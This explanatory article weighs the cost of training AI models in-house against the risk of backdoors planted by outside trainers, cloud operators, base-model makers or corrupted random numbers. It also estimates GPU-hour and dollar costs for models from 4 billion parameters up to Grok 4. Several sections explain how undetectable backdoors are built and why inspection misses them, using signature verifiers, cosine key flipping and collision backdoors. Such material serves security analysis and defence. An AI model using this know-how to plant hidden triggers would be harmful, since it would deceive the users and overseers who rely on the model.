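# Training AI models in-house: what it costs and whom you must still trust

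## What training in-house is meant to prevent

A machine-learning model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these numbers by working through examples. An organisation trains in-house when it runs this process itself, on machines it owns or rents, for a model it will use. The alternative is to delegate training to a specialist firm or a cloud service. Delegation saves money and spares the client the need for experts, but it lets the trainer plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor so well that no efficient test will find it, provided that some standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Training in-house removes the risk from an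 outside trainer, but how much safer that makes the organisation depends on who else can access the model.

### The bank and its loan classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the danger with a bank that hires a machine-learning firm, which they call Snoogle, to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount and decides whether to approve the loan. The bank holds back some of its own records, runs the finished classifier on them and counts the mistakes. This makes it hard for Snoogle to cheat on accuracy, since the bank would notice a bad classifier at once. But the test records come from the bank's ordinary business, so they won't reveal behaviour that only a very unusual input triggers.

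Snoogle can build a mechanism into the classifier that responds to tiny, deliberate changes in a loan application, and then sell a "profile-cleaning" service. Snoogle tells the applicant which details to change, such as the last digits of the requested amount, and the classifier approves the loan.

The paper concludes that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a planted backdoor. Or Zamir, one of its four authors, went a little further in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Finding vulnerabilities in machine learning* (2022). He called it "inherently dangerous" to use a network just as someone else trained it, or even to trust a server outside one's physical possession to run it. Training in-house addresses the first danger, but it addresses the second only if the organisation also owns the machines that run the network.

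### Backdoors and undetectable backdoors

The formal definition has three algorithms in it. *Train* is the honest procedure: it takes labelled examples and returns a classifier *h*, which answers +1 or −1 (approve or refuse, in the bank's case). *Backdoor* is the dishonest procedure. It also takes examples and returns a classifier, call it *g*, but it has a second output, the backdoor key. *Activate* takes an input *x* together with the key and returns a new input *x′* such that

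- *x′* lies within a small fixed distance of *x*, and
- *g*(*x′*) = −*g*(*x*), so that the answer flips.

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifiers that *Backdoor* produces from those that *Train* produces. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of a security parameter *n*, which the attacker can raise to make the backdoor harder to detect. It cannot distinguish the classifiers if it is almost equally likely to flag an honest model and a backdoored one, meaning that the gap between the two probabilities shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*² or any other inverse power of *n*.

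The definition is always relative to a particular honest procedure. It implies that *g* is about as accurate as *h*, because measuring accuracy is an efficient test, and that inputs which trigger the backdoor are vanishingly rare in ordinary data. The bank's good test results are therefore no evidence against a backdoor of this kind.

How much the tester may see makes a large difference. Under black-box undetectability the tester can only submit inputs and look at the answers. Under white-box undetectability the tester gets the complete description of the model, with its architecture and every weight, and the training data as well. The white-box guarantee is the stronger one, because somebody who holds the weights can also run the model on any input. (The two terms describe the access of the person looking for the backdoor. Much of the security literature uses them for the access of the attacker.)

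Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* links black-box and white-box testing to two reasons for outsourcing. A company without machine-learning experts hands over its data, lets the contractor choose the model, and can do little more than try out what comes back, which is black-box testing. A company that has the experts but lacks the computing power sets the architecture and training procedure in advance and examines the result closely, which is white-box testing. In-house training would suit the second company much better, since it only has to add machines.

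A backdoor in this sense differs from an adversarial example, which is a slightly altered input that fools an honestly trained model. Anyone can search for adversarial examples, but making a backdoored input requires the key. The backdoor also needs a smaller change to the input. For inputs with *d* coordinates, Goldwasser and colleagues put the perturbation at around √*d* for naturally occurring adversarial examples and around *d* to the power ε for their backdoor, where ε can be a very small positive number. A training method that guaranteed a model had no adversarial examples would not protect against a dishonest trainer, who could still deliver a model that looks as if it came from that method but has a backdoor for every input.

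### A backdoor made from a digital signature

The black-box construction works on any classifier. The paper first builds a simpler version without cryptography, which shows why the full version needs it. The trainer divides the input's coordinates into *n* groups and picks a random secret string of *n* bits. A small extra circuit in the network checks whether each group has an odd or even number of non-negative coordinates and compares the results with the string. If all *n* results match, the circuit overrides the classifier. Any given input has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of matching a randomly chosen string, so testing will almost certainly miss the backdoor. Someone who knows the string can make any input match by changing the sign of at most one coordinate in each group.

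The weakness is that the secret string is stored in the network, so anyone who reads the network can use the backdoor. So can anyone who collects enough backdoored inputs to work out the string. A digital signature removes this weakness. A signature scheme has a secret signing key, which produces signatures on messages, and a public verification key, which checks them. The verification key is of no practical help in forging a signature.

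1. The trainer generates a key pair, builds the verification key into the model and keeps the signing key. The signing key is the backdoor key.
2. The model treats every input as three pieces: the main content *w*, a single bit *y*, and a slot σ just long enough to hold a signature.
3. A verifier runs beside the classifier and checks whether σ is a valid signature on the message made up of *w* and *y*.
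4. If the check fails, the classifier's answer goes out unchanged. If it succeeds, the verifier takes over, and the output is whatever *y* dictates.

To clean an applicant's profile, the holder of the signing key leaves *w* unchanged, sets *y* to the answer the applicant wants, signs the pair and writes the signature into the slot. If signatures are *n* bits long, at most *n* + 1 bits of the input change. The signature depends on the content, so a customer who has bought one cleaned profile cannot use it to clean another. Because of this property, which the paper calls non-replicability, Snoogle can keep charging for each new profile.

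The input must be longer than the signature, as the proof assumes. Signatures in common use take up several hundred bits, more than a loan amount can spare, so describing the change as a few altered digits is a simplification. Images have far more room. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) builds the construction for image classifiers. The attacker hides a message and its signature in the lowest-order bits of chosen pixels. A decoder extracts them, a verifier checks them, and a switch replaces the network's prediction if the signature is valid. The honestly trained classifier is left unchanged, so its ordinary accuracy does not suffer. The design is weaker than the original in one respect, because the signed message contains only a text of the attacker's choosing and the image's true label, and nothing ties it to the rest of the picture. On that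 description, anyone who obtained one signed image could copy its message and signature into another.

The bank cannot find the signature backdoor by querying the model, even with more queries, because the backdoored model and the original give the same answer on every input except those that contain a valid signature. A tester who found an input on which they differ would have forged a signature, which nobody can do efficiently if the signature scheme is secure. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert, and nearly all of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

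Someone who can read the weights might be able to find the backdoor, because the verifier has to be somewhere in the model. Michael Kim, another of the paper's authors, told Quanta Magazine that the verifier might be no more than a piece of Python code attached to the network. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026), lecture notes by one of his co-authors and two student scribes, states that someone with the weights could inspect the verification circuit directly. An attacker can make this harder by using a signature scheme based on lattice problems. The verifier then fits into a neural network only four layers deep, which could be placed inside a larger one with little overhead. But the 2022 paper does not prove that such a network would pass for a naturally trained one, and the best-known formal notion of program obfuscation is too weak to supply the proof. Inspection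 therefore might or might not find this backdoor. Even an inspector who found the verifier could not produce an input that triggers the backdoor.

The same paper describes a second backdoor, for simple networks with a single hidden layer, that inspecting every weight does not reveal. To plant it, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) later showed how to plant a related kind of backdoor in a large class of deeper networks.

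The signature backdoor, by contrast, requires the power to alter the model, because honest training does not produce a signature verifier with a stranger's key in it. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes such a verifier as an extra component in the definition of the network. A contractor who delivers the finished model has this power, as does an intruder who can overwrite the stored weights or an employee who can edit the model's code. Someone who has only written some of the web pages in the training data does not, at least not directly. The bank's exact gain from training its own classifier is that it takes this power away from Snoogle, but it must then ask who else has it.

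### Four degrees of in-house training

"We train our own models" can describe several quite different arrangements. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC NZ) and agencies in Britain, the United States, Japan and elsewhere jointly issued *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), which covers organisations ranging from those that supply only the training data and outsource the rest to those that develop in-house. It lists the components that an organisation or its vendor may have to obtain from others: data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. The table applies this list to four arrangements and adds the organisation's own staff and its source of random numbers.

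| Arrangement | What the organisation does itself | Whom it still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch on owned machines | Chooses the data and the code, runs the training, keeps the weights | Suppliers of data; authors of libraries and compilers; makers of chips and servers; the source of random numbers; its own staff |
| Training from scratch on rented machines | The same, in someone else's data centre | All of the above, and the cloud operator with its staff |
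| Further training of a downloaded base model | Adapts a model that others have already trained on broad data | Everyone in the first row (or the second, if it rents), the maker of the base model, everyone whom that maker trusted, and the site that distributes the file |
| Fine-tuning through a provider's interface | Supplies examples and chooses some settings | The provider, for the base model, the code, the random numbers, the machines and the running of the result; its own data suppliers and staff |

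Only the first arrangement removes every outside party who could edit the model directly. Even then, outsiders wrote nearly all of the software and made all of the chips.

Renting machines brings back one such party, the cloud operator. It controls the computers that run the code and store the weights, even though it did not agree to train anything and may have no interest in the model. Zamir's warning about servers outside one's possession was about running a finished model, but it applies at least as well to training, since an operator who could tamper with a computation on those servers could tamper with the weights or the random numbers.

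The word "in-house" is most likely to mislead in the third arrangement. The organisation trains the model on its own data and perhaps on its own machines, but most of what the model can do was determined before the organisation received it. If the maker of the base model built in a verifier, further training might not remove it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any neural network can be rebuilt so that further training by gradient descent, the usual method, leaves it unchanged. The organisation does at least hold the weights and can read them, as a white-box tester can.

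The second and third of the four are hard to rank by risk. A cloud operator who wanted to plant a backdoor would have to target a particular customer while that customer's job was running. The maker of a base model would have planted it once, before publication, against everyone who downloads the model. A bank with enemies of its own might worry more about the cloud operator, while one that wants to avoid an attack that hits many organizations at once might worry more about the maker of the base model.

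Fine-tuning through an interface is barely in-house training. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains the model on its own machines. If the provider also keeps the weights, the customer can only send queries to the model, and with this black-box access it provably cannot detect the signature-based backdoor. The provider could even leave the network unchanged and run the signature verifier beside it on its own server. The customer therefore has to trust the provider as the bank had to trust Snoogle.

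At OpenAI, this fourth route is closing in any case. OpenAI notified developers of changes to its self-serve fine-tuning on 7 May 2026. According to its *Deprecations* page, since 2 July an organisation that has not run a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer start a fine-tuning job, and from 6 January 2027 active customers will no longer be able to start one either. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

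### How a backdoor gets in

A backdoor can enter a model through five channels: the training data; the random numbers that set the initial weights and the order of the examples; the weights themselves, before or after training; the code, including the compiler that turns a model into machine instructions; and the hardware. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) gives a more detailed breakdown, listing two dozen points at which an attacker could intervene between the collection of data and the use of the model. The channels differ in how much the attacker can see. In the code-poisoning attack described in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020), the attacker slips lines into a shared software repository and never sees the training data, the running code or the finished model. Snoogle, as the bank's contractor, had the data, the random numbers,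 the code and the weights, whereas a data supplier or library author usually has only one of these.

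## What it costs to train a model yourself

An organisation that doesn't want an outside trainer to handle its weights has to pay for the training itself. For a loan classifier like the bank's, the computing costs almost nothing. Training a language model costs anywhere from a few thousand dollars to several hundred million, and one short formula gives a first estimate across that range.

### From model size to dollars

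Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplications and additions. A training run takes about 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP, where *N* is the number of parameters (the weights) and *D* is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. For each token, the model does two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more per weight.

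The bank can use the same formula if it counts loan applications instead of tokens. Suppose its network has a million weights and goes through 100,000 past applications a hundred times. That comes to 6 × 10¹³ FLOP, which one modern chip could in theory do in less than a second. The real run might take minutes, because so small a network would not keep the chip busy. A laptop would be enough, so hiring Snoogle saves the bank the cost of experts rather than computing.

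Language models need far more. Their training costs are usually estimated using Nvidia's H100, a GPU (a chip that does many calculations in parallel) with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so a good run might reach 40% of the peak. At that rate, one GPU-hour provides about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Training a model with 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text takes 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 1,700 GPU-hours.

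*LinMix* (2026), a paper on choosing the mixture of training texts, reports runs of nearly this size. Its 4-billion-parameter models were each trained on 80 billion tokens, which took 1,700 GPU-hours, or a little over two days on 32 GPUs of the H100's generation. At 40% of peak, the formula predicts about 1,350 GPU-hours. The actual runs used default code without special tuning and reached about 32% of peak, so 40% is a little optimistic for a team without specialists. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume only 15–35% of peak for pretraining (the long first stage on general text) on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections.

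The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and on-demand machines had sold out. By mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Rents for newer chips have since fallen. *AI算力市場變天？*, from Taiwan's NOWnews, reports that the hourly rent of Nvidia's B200 fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. The 4-billion-parameter model costs about $4,700 to train at $2.74 an hour, or $6,000 at the advertised price.

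Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is at the other end of the range. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, estimates that its training took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and lists it as the largest known run. At 40% of peak, that is about 350 million H100-hours. A separate Epoch AI estimate, based on what is known about the earlier Grok 3, is 246 million hours and $490 million, at $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. The FLOP and 246-million-hour estimates are consistent only if the chips ran at about 57% of their 16-bit peak, which would be unusually good. xAI's public statements are often vague, and Epoch AI warns that its estimates of both FLOP and hours are very uncertain. At $2.74 an hour, the training would cost between $670 million and $960 million.

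### What a headline figure leaves out

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a widely quoted training budget of $5.576 million for V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million of those hours. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training, which turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, took 5,000.

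The arithmetic supports these numbers, though some commentators doubted them. V3 is a mixture of experts, which means each token passes through only some of the weights, about 37 billion of 671 billion, and only these active weights count in the formula. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general scaling rules to predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. Its cost estimate of $2.9 million is only about half of DeepSeek's because it prices a GPU-hour at less than $1.20. At October 2026 rental prices, the same run would cost $7.6 million.

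There is more reason to question what DeepSeek's figure covers. The company's report states that it includes only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. Because the figure is based on GPU-hours, it also leaves out salaries.

These exclusions are large. MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and disclosed their spending on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu compared these sums with the estimated cost of the final training runs for the companies' released models. Final runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. For OpenAI in 2024, the share was 9.6% of about $5 billion. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

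If those shares are typical, a developer spends between four and ten times as much on computing overall as on its final runs. But these estimates are very uncertain. About 40% of MiniMax's training total comes from a single video model that may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Epoch AI also cautions that the OpenAI figures are based on projections that The Information published.

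Small projects also use much more computing time than a single training run takes. The *LinMix* project used about 51,000 GPU-hours, thirty times what one of its 4-billion-parameter models took, and a third of the total went on preliminary work and failed jobs. The team trained some 7,000 tiny models to predict which mixture of texts would work best, which took about 6,600 GPU-hours, nearly four times as many as a 4-billion-parameter run. A firm that wanted one model and no research paper would need fewer runs, but it would still have to choose its data. Mistakes also add to the total. *Pythia* (2023), which documents a family of open models in eight sizes, puts training one model of each size at 136,070 hours on the older A100 chip. The project used four times as many, because the team trained two versions of every model and then had to train them all again.

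The fullest public account of a larger run is for Olmo 3, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its data and code along with the weights. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports calendar time instead of a tally for one run. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished reasoning model, on a cluster of 1,024 H100s reserved for the project. That much time on the cluster costs $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour, or $3.8 million at $2.74.

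The formula gives about 820,000 GPU-hours for 32 billion parameters and the 6.1 trillion tokens listed in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments. The project reserved 1.38 million GPU-hours. Post-training explains some of the difference. It included reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's good attempts at tasks. There is little theory for predicting which settings will work, so the team had to try several. The final reinforcement-learning runs took about five days, at least one of which was lost to instability.

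Staff can cost about as much as hardware. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) breaks down the full development cost of several frontier models, including experiments. Research staff accounted for 29–49%, hardware for 47–64% and energy for 2–6%. Without employee stock, the staff portion drops to 19–33%. A university or ministry would be closer to the lower range if it could hire researchers without offering stock.

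These ratios suggest roughly what a newcomer might spend to develop a model like DeepSeek-V3. If the final run costs $5.6 million and makes up 10–23% of the computing bill, and staff account for 29–49% of total spending, the whole programme would cost about $35 million to $115 million. The ratios come from other companies, so this is not an estimate of DeepSeek's own spending.

A newcomer could also do better by copying what already works. Denain and Wu reason that companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments and therefore spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax's share fits that expectation but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to show whether it is right. The Olmo project's published recipe would spare an imitator some experiments, but anyone who reuses the project's code and data has to trust them.

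### What each arrangement costs

The costs in the table assume a price of $2.74 per GPU-hour. The GPU-hours for several public projects come from *Buy versus Build an LLM*, and those for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, come from *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). The dollar amounts are approximate because several of these projects used relatives of the H100 that rent for somewhat more or less. The amounts also exclude staff and most of the experiments.

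| Project | GPU-hours | Rent at $2.74 an hour | Source of the hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-billion-parameter model, from scratch | 1,700 | $4,700 | *LinMix* |
| Llama-SEA-LION 70B, adapted from a base model | 76,000 | $209,000 | *Buy versus Build an LLM* |
| Olmo 3 32B, from scratch | 1.38 million | $3.8 million | *Olmo 3* |
| DeepSeek-V3, from scratch | 2.79 million | $7.6 million | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
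| Apertus 70B, from scratch | about 6 million | $16 million | *Buy versus Build an LLM* |
| Llama 3.1 405B, from scratch | 30.8 million | $85 million | *Rethinking LLM Advancement* |
| Grok 4, from scratch | 246 million | $670 million | Epoch AI |

Adapting a downloaded base model is by far the cheapest way to get a large model whose weights the organisation holds. AI Singapore, a national programme, continued pretraining a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 200 billion tokens to improve it in Southeast Asian languages. Apertus, a Swiss public project, used about 79 times as many GPU-hours to train a model of the same size from scratch.

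(The same collection lists a smaller SEA-LION model, with 9 billion parameters, at 1,350 GPU-hours for what looks like a similar amount of text. That would require more than twice the H100's peak speed, so the number probably covers only a later stage of the work.)

Most firms need to teach a model much less than a new language. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 million tokens of company documents takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or twenty minutes of one GPU's time, which costs about a dollar. The actual cost will be higher, because training such a model takes more memory than one GPU has and the firm will run the job several times, but a small firm can afford it. The main expense is staff time to prepare examples and test the result. Reinforcement learning can raise the cost again. For MiniMax-M1, a model with 456 billion parameters, this stage alone used 512 H800 GPUs for three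 weeks and cost about $530,000.

Where a provider still offers fine-tuning through its interface, the customer pays for the training job and then for each use of the model.

Most of the models in the table could be trained from scratch on rented machines. A university group can afford a model with a few billion parameters, and the whole *LinMix* project would cost about $140,000 at October's rental prices. A model like Olmo 3 needs a well-funded institute or a large firm. Apertus, at perhaps $16 million for the computing, is an example of what a state can do. For larger models, money alone may not be enough, because the organisation also needs a cluster large enough to finish training in a reasonable time. Grok 4's run would have taken about 27 years on the 1,024 GPUs that trained Olmo 3.

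Buying the machines takes a larger upfront investment than renting them. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Few organisations need a gigawatt. An H100, with its share of servers, switches and cooling, draws at most about 1.7 kilowatts, so a cluster of 1,024 needs less than two megawatts. At the same price per watt, the cluster would cost about $66 million, though a small buyer might well pay more. Renting it costs about $25 million a year, so buying would pay for itself after nearly three years of uninterrupted use. Faster chips will be on sale by then.

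Frontier laboratories can keep their chips busy for that long, so ownership or a private long-term contract suits them. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* found that pricing the chip hours for their models at cloud rates gave totals about twice as high as spreading the hardware's purchase price over its useful life. But many companies whose business is making models still rent. Denain and Wu note from MiniMax's disclosures that it uses only cloud services for its research and development. Z.ai relies mainly on outside providers.

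### How far an affordable model falls short

The bank's loan classifier has no shortfall, since spending a billion dollars on it would not make it better. For a general language model, the gap is wide. Olmo 3 used about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the formula, roughly one four-hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a 400-fold increase takes a little under four years. An organisation with $3.8 million to spend on a run therefore has about as much compute as the leaders used in 2021, but better data and methods than anyone had then.

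The $4,700 model gets less than 1% of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With some further training, the $4,700 model might do a narrow job, like sorting letters by subject, but it would make a poor general assistant.

Even the 4-billion-parameter model's price is somewhat low, because 100 billion tokens is a short training run by current standards. The Chinchilla rule, an older rule of thumb, recommends about 20 tokens per parameter as the best use of a fixed amount of compute. Developers now go far beyond it, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a large one of similar quality. Olmo 3 was trained on about 190 tokens per parameter and Apertus on more than 200. At 200 tokens per parameter, the 4-billion-parameter model would need 800 billion tokens and 13,500 GPU-hours, at a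 cost of about $37,000.

Clever design can make up for a good deal of missing compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* compares DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier. Llama used eleven times as many GPU-hours, on better chips, and performed about as well or worse. A team with a tenth of the leaders' compute can therefore hope to catch up with where they were last year, but a gap of four hundred times is much harder to close, particularly since the leaders can adopt published improvements too. *Olmo 3* describes the updated 32-billion-parameter model as the best fully open one of its size, meaning the best among models whose makers also publish their data and code. That is the relevant comparison for someone who wants to inspect everything, but it doesn't show how the model would fare against the best commercial systems.

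### Falling prices and rising budgets

The comparison between V3 and Llama also shows how quickly better designs can make a given level of performance cheaper. Rents, however, have lately risen. The H100's market price in October 2026 was about 60% above the low of a year earlier, though this figure compares a transaction index with an older contract price. An organisation whose needs stay the same can therefore expect to meet them for less each year, but only if it keeps up with new methods, and it shouldn't count on cheaper machines.

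The record cost of a training run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, about doubling every year, according to Epoch AI estimates charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. The total budgets of the leading companies have risen faster. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that goes on serving customers, but the quarter's total would pay for Grok 4's final training run about twenty times over.

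An organisation with a fixed budget therefore gets a better model every year but still falls further behind the best one. Whether this matters depends on what the model is for. A hospital that wants its letters summarised can stop improving its model once the summaries are good enough, but a software company has to keep improving its model if its rivals use the strongest coding model available.

A firm with $200,000 to spend on training from scratch could buy about 73,000 GPU-hours. That is enough to train a 9-billion-parameter model on just under 2 trillion tokens, if the first attempt works and the firm needs no experiments. For about the same money, it could start, as AI Singapore did, from a 70-billion-parameter model that another developer had already spent millions of GPU-hours training. Only an organisation that cared a great deal about not having to trust the base model's developer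 would choose the smaller model.

Renting also makes sense for this kind of work. AI Singapore's job used 128 H100s for about three weeks and 64 of the newer H200s for about eight days. A firm that runs such a job once or twice a year has no use for the chips in between. Most organisations that train "in-house" therefore adapt a downloaded model on rented machines, and have to trust both the cloud operator and the maker of the base model.

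## Backdoors planted through the randomness of training

The bank could train its loan classifier on a laptop, using its own records and code that its staff had read line by line, but it would still need random numbers. Training uses them to set the initial weights, shuffle the examples, and often alter the examples slightly so that the model generalises better. Programmers usually call a library function for these numbers, which gets them from an algorithm or a chip. An attacker who controls only these numbers can plant the second backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, which reading every weight does not reveal.

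### Flipping every feature at once

This backdoor works on a training method called random Fourier features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The method produces a network with one hidden layer of *m* units, which classifies an input *x* by the formula

*h*(*x*) = sign( Σᵢ *wᵢ* · cos(2π(⟨*gᵢ*, *x*⟩ + *bᵢ*)) ), with *i* running from 1 to *m*.

The input *x* is a list of *d* numbers. Each *gᵢ* is a list of *d* random numbers from the standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), and ⟨*gᵢ*, *x*⟩ is the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Each *bᵢ* is a random shift between 0 and 1. The computer draws the *gᵢ* and *bᵢ* once, and training sets only the weights *wᵢ*, which determine how much each cosine counts for or against the loan.

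A cosine repeats after every full turn, so adding a whole number to ⟨*gᵢ*, *x*⟩ + *bᵢ* leaves the cosine unchanged, while adding a whole number plus one half reverses its sign.

To exploit this, the attacker picks a secret list of *d* numbers, *s*, as the backdoor key. With honest features, ⟨*gᵢ*, *s*⟩ could take any value. The attacker instead draws each *gᵢ* so that ⟨*gᵢ*, *s*⟩ falls very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5, −1.5 or 3.5. To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds *s* to the input:

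cos(2π(⟨*gᵢ*, *x* + *s*⟩ + *bᵢ*)) = cos(2π(⟨*gᵢ*, *x*⟩ + *bᵢ*) + 2π⟨*gᵢ*, *s*⟩) ≈ −cos(2π(⟨*gᵢ*, *x*⟩ + *bᵢ*)).

Suppose ⟨*gᵢ*, *x*⟩ + *bᵢ* is 0.1 for some applicant, which gives a cosine of 0.81. If ⟨*gᵢ*, *s*⟩ is 3.5, adding the key raises 0.1 to 3.6, and the cosine becomes −0.81. The cosine changes sign in every hidden unit, so the sum changes sign too and a refusal becomes an approval.

This doesn't depend on the weights *wᵢ*, so the attacker doesn't need to know them, the training data, or the procedure that fitted the weights to the data. The proof does assume that no input lies extremely close to the boundary between approval and refusal, where small errors in the half-integers could change the decision.

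The attacker barely has to change the features. For inputs with 10,000 coordinates, one setting allowed by the proof gives a key with 100 non-zero entries, each about 2. An honest feature's inner product with this key is never more than 0.5 from the nearest half-integer. The attacker could close this gap by shifting 100 of the feature's 10,000 entries by a few thousandths each.

### Why inspection does not find the key

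The corrupt features fall into thin, evenly spaced layers along the direction of *s*, an arrangement cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". They follow the ordinary bell curve along any direction at right angles to *s*. The inspector would struggle to find the direction of *s* in a space with thousands of dimensions.

This difficulty is closely related to Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), a problem that Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang introduced in 2021. A solver receives many pairs (*y*, *z*), where *y* is a list of Gaussian numbers, and must determine which of two versions it received. In the first, *z* is a random number between 0 and 1, while in the second it is the fractional part of γ⟨*y*, *s*⟩ plus a small error, where *s* is a secret direction and γ is a fixed scaling factor. In the second version, keeping only those *y* whose *z* is close to 1/2 yields the pancakes.

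Bruna and colleagues proved that CLWE is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Nobody has proved this lattice problem is hard, but no efficient solution is known. Much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers also depends on the problem being hard.

To finish the proof, suppose that a bank employee had an efficient test for telling backdoored classifiers from honest ones. A cryptographer could then tell whether a batch of samples was Gaussian or pancake-shaped by running the honest training code on them and applying the employee's test to the resulting classifier. If the lattice assumption holds, nobody can do that efficiently, so the employee's test cannot exist.

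Even if the bank demanded a proof that the agreed code ran on the agreed data, the attacker would pass, because only the random number generator had changed. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a similar attack on networks with a single layer of ReLUs, units that output zero for any negative number. In this attack, the corrupt features vary more than they should along a hidden direction with few non-zero entries. Their proof relies on a different assumption, that the planted clique problem is hard.

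One weakness of the cosine backdoor is that the attacker always adds the same key. Anyone who sees an application before and after the change can find the key by subtracting one from the other, then use it on any other application. The signature backdoor avoids this because it needs a new signature each time.

The backdoor also gives its owner less power than it seems to. Bogdanov and colleagues, crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, point out that an efficient attacker without the key can find stronger adversarial examples in the same network than the key provides. A bank that used this method would therefore have a fragile classifier even if nobody had tampered with its random numbers. The 2022 result is better evidence that corrupt randomness can go unnoticed than that it gives an attacker something valuable.

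### Making different inputs look alike

A small change to the construction, described in lecture notes by Vaikuntanathan and colleagues, gives a different kind of backdoor. The inner products fall near whole numbers instead of half-integers, so adding the key *s* to an input *x* leaves every cosine unchanged. The model then gives *x* and *x* + *s* the same answer, even if they are far apart. An attacker might use this collision to make an image-comparison system report a false match.

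Bogdanov and colleagues plant collisions in deep networks. The first layer multiplies the *n* numbers of the input by a matrix *A* of Gaussian random numbers with *m* rows, where *m* is much smaller than *n*, and stays frozen during training. Such random compression is standard because it approximately preserves the distances between inputs. The later layers can train freely as long as they neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel values.

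The attacker changes only how the computer draws the matrix:

1. Pick a key *z*, a random list of *n* entries that are each +1 or −1.
2. For each row of the matrix, pick a target number very close to zero.
3. Draw the row from the Gaussian distribution, restricted to rows whose inner product with *z* equals the target.

In an honestly sampled matrix, a row's inner product with *z* is typically about √*n* in size, but the attacker can make it about 2^(*n*/*m*) times smaller. The first layer then gives almost the same output for *x* and *x* + *z*, and the later layers keep the two close together because they cannot stretch distances much.

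The main theorem bounds how visible the change is and how much the key helps an attacker. It measures visibility by total variation distance, the largest gap that any test, however slow, could have between its probability of flagging a backdoored model and its probability of flagging an honest one. This distance is at most Õ(√(*m*/*n*)), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The backdoor's strength measures how much closer the key holder's collisions are. A strength of 1,000 means that even the worst collision the key produces is at least 1,000 times closer than the best one an efficient attacker can find without the key. If the lattice assumption holds, the strength grows roughly as 2^(*n*/*m*) / √(*nm*), divided by a further term for the distortion in the later layers.

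If the first layer compresses an input of 10,000 numbers to 100, the distance is about √(100/10,000) = 0.1. If a model were equally likely to be honest or backdoored, even a tester with unlimited computing power would correctly guess which it was at most 55% of the time. The strength is about 2¹⁰⁰ / 1,000, or 10²⁷.

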